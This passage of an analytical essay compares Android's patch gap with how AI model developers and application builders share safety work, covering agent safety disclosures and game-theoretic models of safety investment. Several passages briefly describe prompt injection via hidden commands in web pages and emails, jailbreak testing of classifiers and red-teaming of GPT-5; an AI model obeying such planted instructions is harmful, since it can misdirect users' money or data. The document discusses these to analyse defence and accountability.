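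Even these records may overstate how well handset makers patch their phones, since a phone can show a patch level without having every patch. Schlabs (2018), in *The Android ecosystem contains a hidden patch gap*, described tests in which the German firm Security Research Labs checked phones for the patches themselves and found that some makers regularly missed some. The firm then corrected its first results, which had exaggerated the problem because the tests counted patches modified by the makers as missing and mixed unofficial versions of Android with official ones. The corrected results still showed a gap, but a smaller one, and some makers had very good records.

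In most of these cases, Google or a chip company had made the fix, but the handset maker delivered it late or not at all. The cases therefore don't show that Google failed to invest. The core vendor's spending is necessary, but its value depends on a second firm, which pays to deliver the fix and may gain little from doing so quickly.

Google has also been slow to deliver fixes. In the summer of 2022 its bug-hunting team, Project Zero, found five exploitable flaws in the software for Arm's Mali graphics chips. Arm fixed them by August, but months later phones from Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo and Google itself were still vulnerable, as reported in SecurityWeek's *Project Zero Flags ‘Patch Gap’ Problems on Android*. Arm was the core vendor in this case, and Google was one of the integrators.

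Tim Willis of Project Zero calls this earlier delay the "upstream patch gap", the time between a supplier having a fix and the firms that depend on it putting that fix into their products. In 2025 Project Zero began a trial to shorten it. The team already gave vendors 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details, plus 30 days for the patch to spread if they met the deadline. Under the trial, about a week after reporting a flaw, it also announces which vendor and product the report concerns and when the 90 days run out, without giving technical details. A handset maker that watches for these announcements can ask its supplier when to expect a fix and set aside people to test it.

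### Fewer and larger bulletins

In 2025 Google began putting most fixes into four large bulletins a year, in March, June, September and December. The others contain only urgent fixes, mainly for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Google judges urgency by the actual threat, so a flaw rated "critical" for severity can still wait for the quarterly bulletin. The July 2025 edition was the first of 120 bulletins to list no vulnerabilities, and the September edition listed 119.

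The case for the change is that makers were already failing to keep up. Many had never promised monthly updates for cheaper phones. Android Authority explains that with fewer patches to merge in most months, makers may deliver the urgent ones sooner and to more models. *Change in cadence of Android Security Bulletins* (2025), a notice for business customers on Google's Android Enterprise Community forum, states that the schedule does not increase the risk from non-critical flaws and that makers may ship fixes before the bulletin includes them.

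The objection is to how long a finished fix stays secret and unused. Makers used to get about one month's notice, and GrapheneOS said the new period was around three months. During that time, tens of thousands of engineers at dozens of companies can see the patches, and a leak would give attackers a list of holes in unpatched phones. GrapheneOS would prefer a three-day embargo.

GrapheneOS also shows how early a determined integrator can ship fixes. By the end of November 2026, an optional version of its system contained the Android patches planned for every bulletin up to May 2027. Other makers could ship those patches too, but they don't have to for months. GrapheneOS supports only a couple of dozen Pixel models, so its speed isn't a fair measure of what Samsung could do with 20,000 variants. But its early release means that much of the delay comes from handset makers' workload and priorities,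 and that Google has set its calendar around them.

Whether the change made phones safer depends on how many slow makers now deliver more fixes and how often patches leak, neither of which outsiders can easily see. The monthly counts of fixes don't settle it. After one fix in January 2026 and none in February, Google listed 129 in March, which CyberScoop reported as the most in a month since April 2018. That fits the plan for larger quarterly releases. November was not supposed to be a large month, yet Google listed 216 fixes, against 25 in October, according to 窓の杜's *2026年11月のAndroidセキュリティ情報、216件の脆弱性* (2026), a report on a Japanese software news site. Arghire (2026), in *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, reported that the worst was a flaw in the framework that let an attacker run code remotely without any action by the user. A handset maker that had planned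 its testing around the quarterly months would have had many more fixes to test in November than it expected.

A more awkward problem is that Google competes with its own customers. Rudra (2026), in *GrapheneOS Isn't Happy With Google Over Pixel's Widening Head Start*, reported a complaint that September's Pixel update fixed flaws in standard Android code that other makers' phones also run. Those fixes were in neither the general bulletin nor the private previews, and GrapheneOS expected other makers to wait until a release due in December. Under the rules of the Android Open Source Project (2025), a phone doesn't need the extra fixes in the Pixel bulletin to claim the latest patch level, so another maker's phone could be officially up to date without them.

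The simple argument that the core vendor will invest in safety assumes that it wants every product built on its core to be equally safe. Google has good reason to want Android as a whole to be safe, but it also gains if buyers think Pixel is the safest Android phone. A one-quarter delay doesn't prove that Google held the fixes back for that reason, but the incentive exists, and it would apply to any core vendor that also sells a finished product, including OpenAI with ChatGPT.

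### What model developers do for every customer

Model developers can usually deliver safety fixes more easily than Google can. Most application builders use the model over the internet, and it runs on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls. If the developer tightens a filter in front of the model, it can protect every product behind that filter the same day.

Changes to the model itself spread more slowly. Builders often stay on a fixed version because a new one might answer differently and break their product. As with Android's patch gap, fixes in the new version don't reach those products until the developer persuades the builders to switch or withdraws the old version.

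Models that anyone can download are closer to Android, but worse in one respect, because their developer cannot add protections or withdraw access after release. OpenAI warned of this in the model card (the document that describes a model and its tests) for its gpt-oss models, released in August 2025. Builders might have to recreate the safeguards that OpenAI runs around its hosted models.

When a business builds on a model, it also gets the developer's safety training. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It calls businesses that build on Claude "operators" and lets them restrict or loosen many of the model's default behaviours. But no operator may unlock help with weapons capable of mass casualties, or have Claude deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Claude should also direct people to emergency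 services when a life is at risk, whatever the operator's instructions. The travel agency gets these protections without having to build them itself, although training makes such behaviour likely and can't guarantee it.

Testing before release is also mostly the model developer's work. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes thousands of hours of attacks by more than 400 outside testers, who tried to get help planning violence, find reliable ways around the safeguards, and hijack the model with hidden instructions. Few application builders could pay for that. OpenAI also tested safeguards for outside developers, but the finished product it tested from end to end was its own, ChatGPT.

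The filters around a model show the advantage of scale most clearly. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained separate models to check Claude's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of dangerous content, mainly about chemical and biological weapons. In an automated test with 10,000 attempts to trick the model, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026 a follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported a much cheaper design that refused only 0.05% of real traffic, after more than 1,700 hours of attacks by testers. A builder with one chatbot would never recover the cost of this research, but a developer can spread it over all its customers, and each improvement makes the filter cheaper for all of them.

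Developers also watch how people use their models. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand payment. Anthropic banned the accounts and built a detector for similar activity. A builder sees only its own users, so it would be unlikely to notice someone who spread such activity across several products.

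Monitoring can put pressure on builders as well. Under checks introduced with GPT-5, OpenAI warns a builder whose product repeatedly sends requests for hazardous information, and can cut off its access to the model. If the builder attaches an anonymous identifier for each user, OpenAI can block the individual instead, which gives the builder a reason to know who is misusing its product. But the monitoring has gaps, because some business customers arrange for the developer to keep no record of their requests.

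Moderation tools are different because the builder has to switch them on. OpenAI offers a free service that scores text and images for categories such as hate, self-harm and violence. In October 2025 it also released gpt-oss-safeguard, two downloadable models that judge content against a policy the builder writes. These tools save the builder most of the development cost, but the builder still has to connect them, choose how strict to be and decide what happens to a message they flag. Until the builder does this, the tools don't protect users, just as an Android patch doesn't protect Samsung phones until Samsung ships it.

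### Which harms the developer can reach

Safety work by the model developer suits harms that look much the same in every product. Instructions for making a nerve agent are as dangerous in a homework helper as in a travel chatbot, so the developer can define the problem once, train the model against it and test for it. The same is true of sexual images of children, much of the hacking help that criminals want, and a model's general tendency to encourage someone who talks about suicide. The developer can recognise these harms from the conversation without knowing much about the product.

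A model developer can't train a model to catch harm that depends on facts outside the conversation. If a travel agency's chatbot quotes last year's cancellation terms, the answer is fluent, polite and harmless by any general standard. Only the agency knows that the terms changed. The developer can train the model to invent less and to rely on the documents it receives, but it can't tell that the agency connected the wrong document.

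The X-ray tool that loses the word "no" from a doctor's dictation is a mixed case. Only the voice model's maker can retrain it, but the maker probably judges it by its total number of wrong words, which counts a lost "no" the same as a lost "the". The diagnostics firm knows which words can change a diagnosis, so it has to either test for them and report the results to the maker, or add a step in which the doctor confirms the sentence.

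Hidden instructions are another mixed case, and they have become more urgent now that many products let a model act for the user. An attacker puts a command in a web page or an email, and a model that reads the text may follow it. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that about 1% of attacks succeeded in its tests of Claude Opus 4.5 working in a web browser with new safeguards, and said that this was still a meaningful risk. A developer can keep lowering that rate for everyone, but the damage from a successful attack depends on what the builder has allowed the model to do. A travel chatbot that can only look up flight times would give the customer a wrong answer, while one that can issue refunds could send the agency's money to a stranger.

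## The view that the work falls between the layers: AI applications

A travel agency's chatbot that can issue refunds therefore needs safety work from both the model developer and the agency. On the third view, each firm does less than it should because it counts on the other. When an Android patch is late, somebody has at least written the fix, but the work missing between a model and an application may be a test that nobody thought to run.

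Each firm has a reasonable excuse. The developer never saw the agency's booking system, and the agency can't look inside the model. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor records make it hard to find where a failure began or who could repair it. According to the study, a firm's reputation can also suffer from problems that began elsewhere in the chain, so it has some reason to look for them.

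The firm at the end of the chain may miss a risk even if it looks for one. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why it may not know about a risk. Its suppliers may keep what they know confidential, or they may not realise that they have created a risk. The risk may also come from the way several firms' technologies interact, and appear only when someone uses the product. This last kind is the most difficult, because the firms could tell each other everything they know and still miss it, so somebody has to test the technologies together.

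Safety spending also helps firms that don't pay for it. In the invented two-firm example, splitting the loss evenly led both firms to skip checks that were worth running, and a real chain has many more firms. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 model developers and found about 9,700 organisations in public documents from November 2022 to October 2026. They argue that a few companies at the top control the resources while use and risk grow quickly at the bottom. Their map leaves out private deals and has the most detail around the large developers, so it probably misses many small application builders.

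### What engineers say about other people's parts

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who worked on AI, including engineers, researchers and project managers. They came from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects, and all but one were men. The participants generally accepted that AI could do harm but saw preventing it as someone else's job, usually someone at another point in the chain.

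One participant near the top of the chain, where people make general-purpose tools, compared the work to building a pipe-making machine that someone else uses to make gun barrels. He couldn't see how he was supposed to prevent harm from a gun that wasn't his.

An engineer in the middle of the chain built machine-translation demonstrations from open-source parts. He didn't take full responsibility for the framework underneath, and he expected the next engineer to know about bias in translations. In his view, "the final responsibility lies at the client's side".

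Even a technical lead who sold finished virtual-reality products to defence companies passed some of the work on. He worried that faults would make his company look bad, but he was glad to leave the customers to programme managers. He was also uneasy about depending on Facebook's headsets, which he described as "putting our foundation on sand".

Some of the reasons were mundane. One participant had no time set aside for such questions and no manager asking about them. Another knew all his current clients but doubted he could keep track of 10,000.

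Some pressures did push companies toward ethical work. One company cancelled a contract after the press reported a customer's unethical use of its software. Nearly half of the participants mentioned privacy laws or similar rules, and privacy and bias were among the problems that engineers did work on. Widder and Nafus think engineers worked on these two because the public cared about them and a team could treat them as a separate task. Companies often left other ethical work undone or gave it to contractors.

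The interviews took place before ChatGPT, and Widder and Nafus found participants partly through their own contacts, so the study can't show how common these attitudes are now. What people say about responsibility is also weak evidence of what their employers spend. The views from the top of the chain are probably the most outdated, since the large model developers now test for misuse and ban customers. The engineer in the middle would be easier to find today, because far more companies now build on parts they didn't make.

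### Thirty agents and what their makers disclose

An AI agent is a product that carries out tasks, such as booking a trip or updating customer records, with little supervision. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues picked 30 widely used or commercially important agents from 95 candidates. Seven of the researchers recorded 45 facts about each agent from public information, as of 31 December 2025. They did no testing of their own. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and companies behind only four of the agents sent substantive comments.

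The AI Agent Index found published safety evaluations of the agent itself for four of the 13 agents it rated most autonomous: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers disclosed no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents in the index, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23.

The index has eight safety fields for each agent, including safeguards, risk evaluation and known incidents. Staufer and colleagues found no information for 135 of the 240 entries. The share of missing entries was 66% for agents that businesses use to automate their work, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents.

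Some of these companies do publish safety information, but only about the underlying model. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer says that many developers "tick the AI safety box" in this way. An agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and the rules its maker gives it, so a good result for the model can give a buyer false confidence in the agent.

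HubSpot's Breeze shows how safety work can fall between firms. HubSpot sells sales and marketing software, and Breeze lets its customers create agents by filling in templates. The agents run on OpenAI's models. HubSpot adds a protective layer and controls which tools an agent may use, but it can't foresee every use. Safeguards for a particular agent are largely up to the customer, who can't inspect the model. Breeze asks for approval before an agent acts unless the customer changes the setting, but agents that start automatically can run without approval. Staufer and colleagues call this arrangement "safety delegation".

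### Why only those four?

All four evaluations came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which also train the models that their agents use. Owning both layers should help with safety. In ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI controls the model, the software around it and the step where the user approves a purchase, so it can choose the best place for a safeguard. It also can't blame a model supplier if the safeguard fails. A company that uses another firm's model can't coordinate the layers in the same way.

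But a company that owns its model may still disclose little about safety. Moonshot, a Chinese company, trains its own models, yet its agent had information in only one of the eight safety fields. That tied it for last place with Manus, which builds on other companies' models. *No One to Blame* (2026), which gives a framework of the ways AI escapes accountability, points out that responsibility can also get lost inside one company when several teams share it.

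Neither a firm's size nor publicity about its product ensures that it publishes a safety evaluation. Microsoft, IBM, SAP and Salesforce all had agents in the index, and none had published an evaluation of the agent itself, although Microsoft's safety reporting was otherwise among the fullest. Amazon threatened legal action over Perplexity's Comet browser, and security researchers showed that a malicious web page could give it commands, but Staufer and colleagues still found no safety evaluation or outside testing of Comet.

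The most likely explanation is a combination of causes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already publish long safety documents about their models, partly because governments and researchers expect them to. Writing another for an agent takes them relatively little extra work, and they already employ people who know how. Even so, they published such evaluations for only a few of their ten products in the index. Thirty products are too few to separate the possible causes, especially because the companies that own both layers are also among the largest and most closely watched.

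### Disclosure is not spending

A company can test a product thoroughly and publish nothing. HubSpot had paid for penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system, but hadn't published the method or the results. Of the 30 agents, 25 had documented compliance standards, most commonly for data security, and 18 had a programme for outsiders to report vulnerabilities. So application builders spend money on safety, at least on the kinds that business customers ask for. The index is stronger evidence that outsiders can't check other safety work than that companies don't do it.

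In June 2026 the AI Agent Index website still carried the 2025 edition, but other counts from 2026 have similar results and the same limitation. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models released since 2021 by nine leading Chinese developers. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and only nine had one by launch. These developers train their own models, so the low count is further evidence that owning the core doesn't by itself lead to disclosure. The limitation is that they may have run tests without publishing the results.

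*Position* (2026), a paper on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, examined public documents for 14 popular image and video generators. Several large services, including Midjourney and Grok Imagine, had no such documents. Among the generators that did, only OpenAI's Sora models had sections devoted to child safety. The paper notes that services without these documents may still have safeguards.

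Direct testing avoids this problem, but it still tends to cover only the model. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that measures whether models refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones, while still answering harmless ones. The index would help a travel agency choose a model, but it doesn't test whether the agency's own chatbot could send a refund to the wrong person.

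### Free riding among deployers

Even if the developer did everything it could, the firms that put agents into service might still check them too little. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) calls these firms deployers and explains the problem with a model of many of them. A deployer that checks its agents pays the full cost but receives only a small part of the benefit, because the checking produces tools, precedents and safety knowledge that others can use.

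In their model each deployer keeps adding checks until

κ′(v) = ϑ(1 − τ)L · ∂s/∂V

The left side is the cost of a little more checking when the deployer already does an amount v. On the right, ϑ is the share of the harm to society that the deployer bears. The next two terms measure how far the agents stray from what people want (1 − τ) and how much work they do (L). The last term is how much s, the share of that work that people can afford to verify, increases when V, the total checking by all deployers, rises slightly.

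The best result for society comes when ϑ is 1, so that a deployer treats all the harm as its own. If we assume for simplicity that each check is equally useful and that the cost of one more check rises in proportion to the number already done, the amount of checking a deployer does is proportional to the share of the harm it bears. A deployer that bears a quarter of the harm, for example, does a quarter of the checking that would be best.

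This is a theory, and Catalini and colleagues don't estimate ϑ for any real industry. It also fits some checks better than others. If the agency discovers that its model obeys commands hidden in PDF files, every firm using that model could benefit. If the agency checks that the chatbot has this year's cancellation terms, only the agency and its customers benefit, so other agencies can't free ride on the check. The agency may still skip that check if customers bear the cost of wrong answers, but making the agency liable for them would solve the problem. Liability wouldn't fully solve the PDF problem, because the agency would still ignore the benefit to everyone else.

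Liability also matters in another part of the paper, where a deployer spends more on checking when it expects to pay more for failures or runs more agents, and less when the agents are better behaved. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to hire experts to check AI where failures are expensive, as in healthcare, financial services and defence, and to do without them where harm is spread thinly and nobody enforces the rules.

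### Builders that do their own testing

That prediction is also a reply to the gap view, because the AI Agent Index left out the applications where we'd expect the most testing. Staufer and colleagues included only general-purpose agents, so a tool made solely for legal analysis or hospital work didn't qualify. The market was also young. Companies had launched 24 of the 30 agents, or given them major new abilities, in 2024 or 2025. Documents and customs normally lag behind new products, although Staufer and colleagues doubt that the gaps will close on their own.

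In medicine, some builders have tested heavily. Hippocratic AI, an American company, makes a system that talks to patients by phone. Its 2024 paper, *Polaris*, reports that more than 1,100 nurses and 130 doctors posed as patients and rated the conversations. That is more than twice the number of outside testers OpenAI reported for GPT-5, though the two groups were looking for different problems. The company reported these results itself, and it also trains its own specialised models, so it isn't purely an application builder.

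Besides regulation, closeness to patients may also matter. In *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), a small interview study, developers said they wanted to prevent harm but ultimately left the responsibility to users. The one who worked on healthcare took that responsibility more personally, because some users' well-being depended directly on the product.

The record in law is more mixed. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which connect a language model to a database of real legal documents. The tools gave false or misleading answers between 17% and 33% of the time. They did better than GPT-4 alone, so the builders' work had reduced errors, but it took outsiders to measure how many remained. The models are old now, and today's error rates may be much lower. Lawyers must also check what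 they file in court, so builders can rely on them to catch errors.

Banks have had rules about this for longer. In 2011, after the financial crisis, American regulators issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on the models that banks use. It made the bank responsible for managing the risk that a model is wrong or misused, even when a vendor built it, according to *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. People independent of the model's builders and owners had to challenge it, and internal auditors provided a further check. Some banks have applied similar practices to language models. OpenAI says Morgan Stanley's own staff graded the accuracy of answers from the bank's assistant for financial advisers, though OpenAI is a supplier describing a valued customer.

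However, the same essay cites figures showing that about 70% of banking firms were using AI agents in some way, while fewer than 12% said their plans for governing them were well defined and properly resourced. Regulation can make a bank responsible for testing, but the bank still needs people who know how to do it.

### Where the safety staff work

The essay's author, a security specialist at a software company, mainly argues that too many of those people work for model developers. He or she uses "factory-gate fallacy" for the belief that safety is finished where the product is made. Airlines have their own safety departments even though Boeing and Airbus build the planes, and hospitals report side effects that a drug's inventor never saw. The author argues that every organisation that uses AI should likewise have someone directly responsible for its safety.

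There are good reasons for specialists to work at the developers. Research into a model's inner workings requires access to the model, and only the developer can look for attacks across most of its customers. Developers also pay more. The essay accepts these points but argues that protecting the models and the computers that run them may need only a few dozen people doing fundamental work. Deciding what an agent may access, testing it and watching what it does needs far more people, who have to work where the agent does.

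The evidence on staffing is thin. The essay cites a 2025 survey of more than 670 professionals in 45 countries, in which about 77% of organisations said they were working on AI governance. About half the people doing that work were in legal, privacy, ethics or compliance departments. An earlier version, *Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed*, concludes that responsibility for governance is spreading "quickly and shallowly" while technical skill stays with the developers. That's plausible, but lawyers can do useful safety work, and the survey doesn't compare the number of safety engineers at developers with the number at application builders.

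The comparison with airlines and banks also leaves out that regulators required those industries to create many of these posts, often after disasters. An application builder outside a regulated field may face no such requirement and have little money. The essay estimates that even smaller companies have about one to one and a half security workers for every hundred employees. At that rate, a start-up with 20 employees would have less than a third of one person's time for all security work, including the safety of its AI.

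## Does one layer's effort replace the other's? Two formal models

A start-up with so little time for safety has to rely on whatever the model developer has already done. If the developer did more, the start-up could perhaps do less without making its product more dangerous. Likewise, a law that makes the start-up do more might lead the developer to do less.

Published spending figures are too poor to settle the question, so researchers have used game theory, which works out what each party would do if it pursued its own interests and expected the others to do the same. Two recent papers apply it to an AI developer and the firms that build on its model. One finds that a mild safety rule for builders can make the product less safe than no rule would, while the other finds that it can't.

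### A developer and a builder share the revenue

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, describe a game between one model developer and one application builder. First, a regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer, the builder, both or neither. The two firms then agree how to split the revenue. Next, the developer brings the model's safety to a level β₀. The builder sees this level and either raises it to β₁ or leaves it unchanged. Finally, customers buy the product, paying more if it is safer. If either firm walks away, neither earns anything.

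In the simplest version of the game, safety is the only thing the firms choose. Their payoffs are

developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

builder: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the developer's share of it, and c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety work is for each firm. Because the costs are quadratic, doubling a firm's safety work quadruples its cost.

The builder moves last, so solving the game starts with its choice. Each unit of safety earns the builder (1 − δ)r, but each further unit costs more than the last. The builder stops when the cost of another unit equals what it earns, after adding (1 − δ)r/2c₁. This amount doesn't depend on β₀, so the builder adds the same amount whatever the developer has done. The developer can work this out in advance, and by the same reasoning it chooses β₀ = δr/2c₀. Without rules, then, neither firm's effort replaces the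 other's.

If the builder's usual addition would leave the product below a required floor, the builder has to add enough to reach the floor, and it will do so as long as it doesn't lose money.

Suppose c₀, c₁ and r are all 1 and the firms split the revenue equally, so δ is 0.5. With no rules, the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the builder raises it to 0.50. Each firm earns 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, leaving 0.1875. Their combined profit would be highest if the developer brought safety to 0.5 and the builder raised it to 1.0. Both firms do too little for the same reason as the two parties who split an accident loss: each pays the full cost of its own work but gets only half of the benefit.

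### How a floor can lower safety

Now suppose the regulator sets a floor of 0.49 for the builder alone, just below the 0.50 the product already reaches. The developer can now do nothing, knowing that the builder will still have to reach 0.49. The developer then receives 0.245 in revenue and has no costs, so it keeps more than the 0.1875 it kept before. The builder also receives 0.245 but has to spend 0.2401, which leaves it 0.0049. That is slightly better than walking away, so the builder complies. It does all the work, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

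Without the rule, the developer would not have tried this, because the builder would have added just its usual 0.25 and the developer would have earned only 0.125.

A fall of 0.01 is tiny, but a lower floor can reduce safety by more. With these numbers, the developer cuts its effort to zero for any floor above 0.375 and below 0.50, and the builder then does exactly what the rule requires. A floor just above 0.375 therefore cuts safety by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by keeping its effort at 0.25, and the rule has no effect.

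The table applies the same formulas to other floors.

| Floor for developer | Floor for builder | Developer reaches | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Builder's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| None | 1.0 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

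A strict rule that applies only to the builder can produce a very safe product. When the rule sets a floor of 1.0, the developer does just enough to keep the builder in the market and takes all the profit. A real builder in that position might well leave.

Floors of 0.5 and 1.0 for the two firms reach the same safety, and both firms earn more than they did with no rules. They could not have got there by agreement alone, because once the developer had spent the money to reach 0.5, the builder would earn 0.3125 by adding its usual 0.25 and only 0.25 by keeping its promise. The developer would expect this and not go to 0.5. The floors let each firm rely on the other, so Laufer and colleagues call them a commitment device. They suggest this may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation, though a company can also ask for rules because they would hurt its competitors more.

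### How far the backfiring result goes

In the one-attribute game with quadratic costs, Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor on the builder lowers safety whenever both firms get a share of the revenue. The range of harmful floors widens as the developer's share grows. If the developer gets 20% of the revenue in the example above, only floors between 0.45 and 0.50 lower safety. If it gets 80%, floors between about 0.30 and 0.50 do.

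*The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026), a later version published in PNAS, lets the firms invest in performance as well as safety. Backfiring still occurs in every quadratic-cost game where both firms would invest in both without a rule. It never occurs when the floor applies only to the developer. Backfiring can still occur when the firms bargain over the revenue split after hearing about the rule. The paper simulates 49,686 games and finds some floors that backfire under each of three standard ways of bargaining.

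In those simulations, though, few floors were harmful and the loss of safety was modest, while a wider range of rules made both firms better off. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer explains that a "weak" floor is one at or below the level of safety the firms would have reached anyway. A regulator often doesn't know that level and could easily set a floor slightly below it.

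The same article compares AI to food. If the law made restaurants inspect every ingredient and put no duties on their suppliers, suppliers might relax their own checks. The analogy illustrates the mechanism well but isn't evidence that it operates. The PNAS paper offers some real comparisons. Amazon, for example, has denied liability for crashes by its delivery contractors on the ground that the contractors are responsible. This shows a powerful company passing responsibility to smaller ones, but not that Amazon cut its safety spending because of a rule on contractors. Laufer and colleagues say that few observable examples of AI safety regulation exist so far.

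### One developer and twenty competing builders

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, starts from a situation much like our travel agency's. Several agencies compete for customers and use chatbots built on one developer's model. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a fine, but the developer loses nothing directly.

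The developer first decides how much safety training to do. Each builder then bargains separately with the developer over the fee for using the model. After that, the builders decide how much safety training to add, and finally they compete for customers.

Tsoy measures safety work by the amount of training data. If the developer uses n units and a builder adds k, the builder's total is k + n^ρ. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the developer's general data carries over to the builder's particular product. If ρ is 0.5, for example, n^ρ is the square root of n, so 25 units of the developer's data help a builder only as much as 5 units of its own. But those 25 units help every builder.

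Accidents become rarer as the total grows, although each unit of data helps less than the one before it. A builder stops adding data when the next unit would cost more than it saves. If we call the total at that point k_m, each builder's own spending is

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

In this model, one layer's effort replaces the other's. Each builder reduces its contribution by the amount the developer contributes, until the developer's contribution reaches k_m and the builders contribute nothing.

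Suppose there are 20 builders, ρ is 0.5, k_m is 12 and every unit of data costs 1. The builders pay a flat subscription, and the developer's bargaining power is 0.5, so it gets half of what each builder gains by using the model. More training by the developer saves the builders money, and half of the saving comes back to the developer in higher fees. The developer stops at n = 25, because one more unit would save the builders 2 in total and bring the developer 1, which is what the unit costs.

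The developer's 25 units of safety are worth 5 to each builder, so each builder adds 7 to reach 12. The builders spend 140 in total. The developer spends 24 rather than 25 because Tsoy counts the model's safety before any extra training as one free unit. Together they spend 164.

The same safety level of 12 could be reached for less. If the developer chose n = 100, its data would contribute 10 to each builder's safety level, and each builder would have to add only 2. The developer would spend 99 and the builders 40, for a total of 139.

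### Why nobody pays the developer to do more

Going from 25 to 100 would cost the developer 75 and save the builders 100. But fees would rise by only half that saving, so the developer would spend 75 to earn 50.

The 20 builders could make the safety work worthwhile for the developer by each paying 2 on top of the normal rise in fees. The developer would come out 15 ahead, and each builder would still save 0.5. But the firms discuss fees only after the developer has trained the model. By then the developer can't get its money back, and a builder has no reason to honour an earlier promise. Each builder would also prefer the other 19 to pay, like the handset makers who all needed the same fix. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem and suggests that a regulator could subsidise the developer's safety work, partly funded by taxes on the firms that benefit.

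The developer's bargaining power therefore determines how much of the work the developer does, even though it bears none of the cost of accidents. Only this bargaining power changes in the next table.

| Developer's bargaining power | Developer's data (n) | Each builder adds | Total cost | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 10 | 203 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 7 | 164 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 64 | 4 | 143 | 12 |
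| 1.0 | 100 | 2 | 139 | 12 |

As the developer's power grows, the builders keep less of the profit, but the developer has more reason to provide safety because it can charge for it. Similarly, in the shared-revenue model, when the two firms have equal costs, giving the developer a bigger share of revenue moves safety work from the builder to the developer. Without a rule, the total stays at 0.50.

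The number of builders also matters. If k_m stayed at 12, a developer with bargaining power of 0.5 would do all the safety work once it had 48 builders. This repeats the argument for the core vendor, except that the developer bears none of the loss and acts because it can charge more.

The type of fee also matters. Developers usually charge application builders for each token (roughly, a piece of a word) that the model reads or writes. This fee raises the builder's cost on every sale and makes the builder less competitive, so the builder loses more than the developer gains. If the builders' products are moderately similar, the developer in the example chooses about 15 units under a per-token fee and 25 under a subscription.

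Competition has the opposite effect on the builders, leading them to invest more in safety. A builder with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, so part of its gain from investing in safety is their loss. In the example, if the products are moderately similar and doubling the data halves the cost of accidents, 20 builders acting together would aim for a total of about 4.4, but competition raises it to 12. The best total for the firms and their customers combined is about 11, ignoring any harm that accidents do to customers.

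When Tsoy also counts that harm, the best level of safety usually rises. It may not, because safer products sell more, and the added use can cause more accidents. This effect can keep the best level from rising only if no amount of safety training would prevent many of the accidents.

### Why only one of the models backfires

In Tsoy's model, requiring builders to reach a total safety level of 10 changes nothing, because they would reach 12 anyway. Requiring 15 raises safety to 15. The developer stays at 25 units, and each builder adds 10 instead of 7.

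One reason is that builders respond differently in the two models when the developer does less. In the shared-revenue model, the builder adds 0.25 and stops, so a developer that cuts back gets a less safe product and less revenue. The floor removes this penalty by forcing the builder to make up the difference. In the 20-builder example, the builders make up the difference even without a floor, so a weak floor gives the developer no new opportunity to cut back.

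This comes from what each model assumes about costs and benefits. Laufer and colleagues assume that each step in safety earns the same revenue and that a firm's own steps get more expensive, so the builder always takes the same number of steps. Tsoy assumes that each unit of data costs the same and prevents fewer accidents than the last, so the builder always stops at the same total. Both are plausible for some safety work. A builder checking its cancellation terms will find the obvious mistakes first and then fewer and fewer, as in Tsoy's model. A builder with one engineer may find that a second week of testing costs much more than the first because other work has to wait, as in Laufer and colleagues' model.

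The second reason is the way the developer gets paid. Under a fixed revenue share, the developer bears none of the builder's costs. When the firms bargain over a fee after the developer has trained the model, a builder that has to spend more on safety will agree to pay less. If each of the 20 builders had to collect one more unit of data because the developer had cut back, each would pay 0.5 less, and the developer would lose 10.

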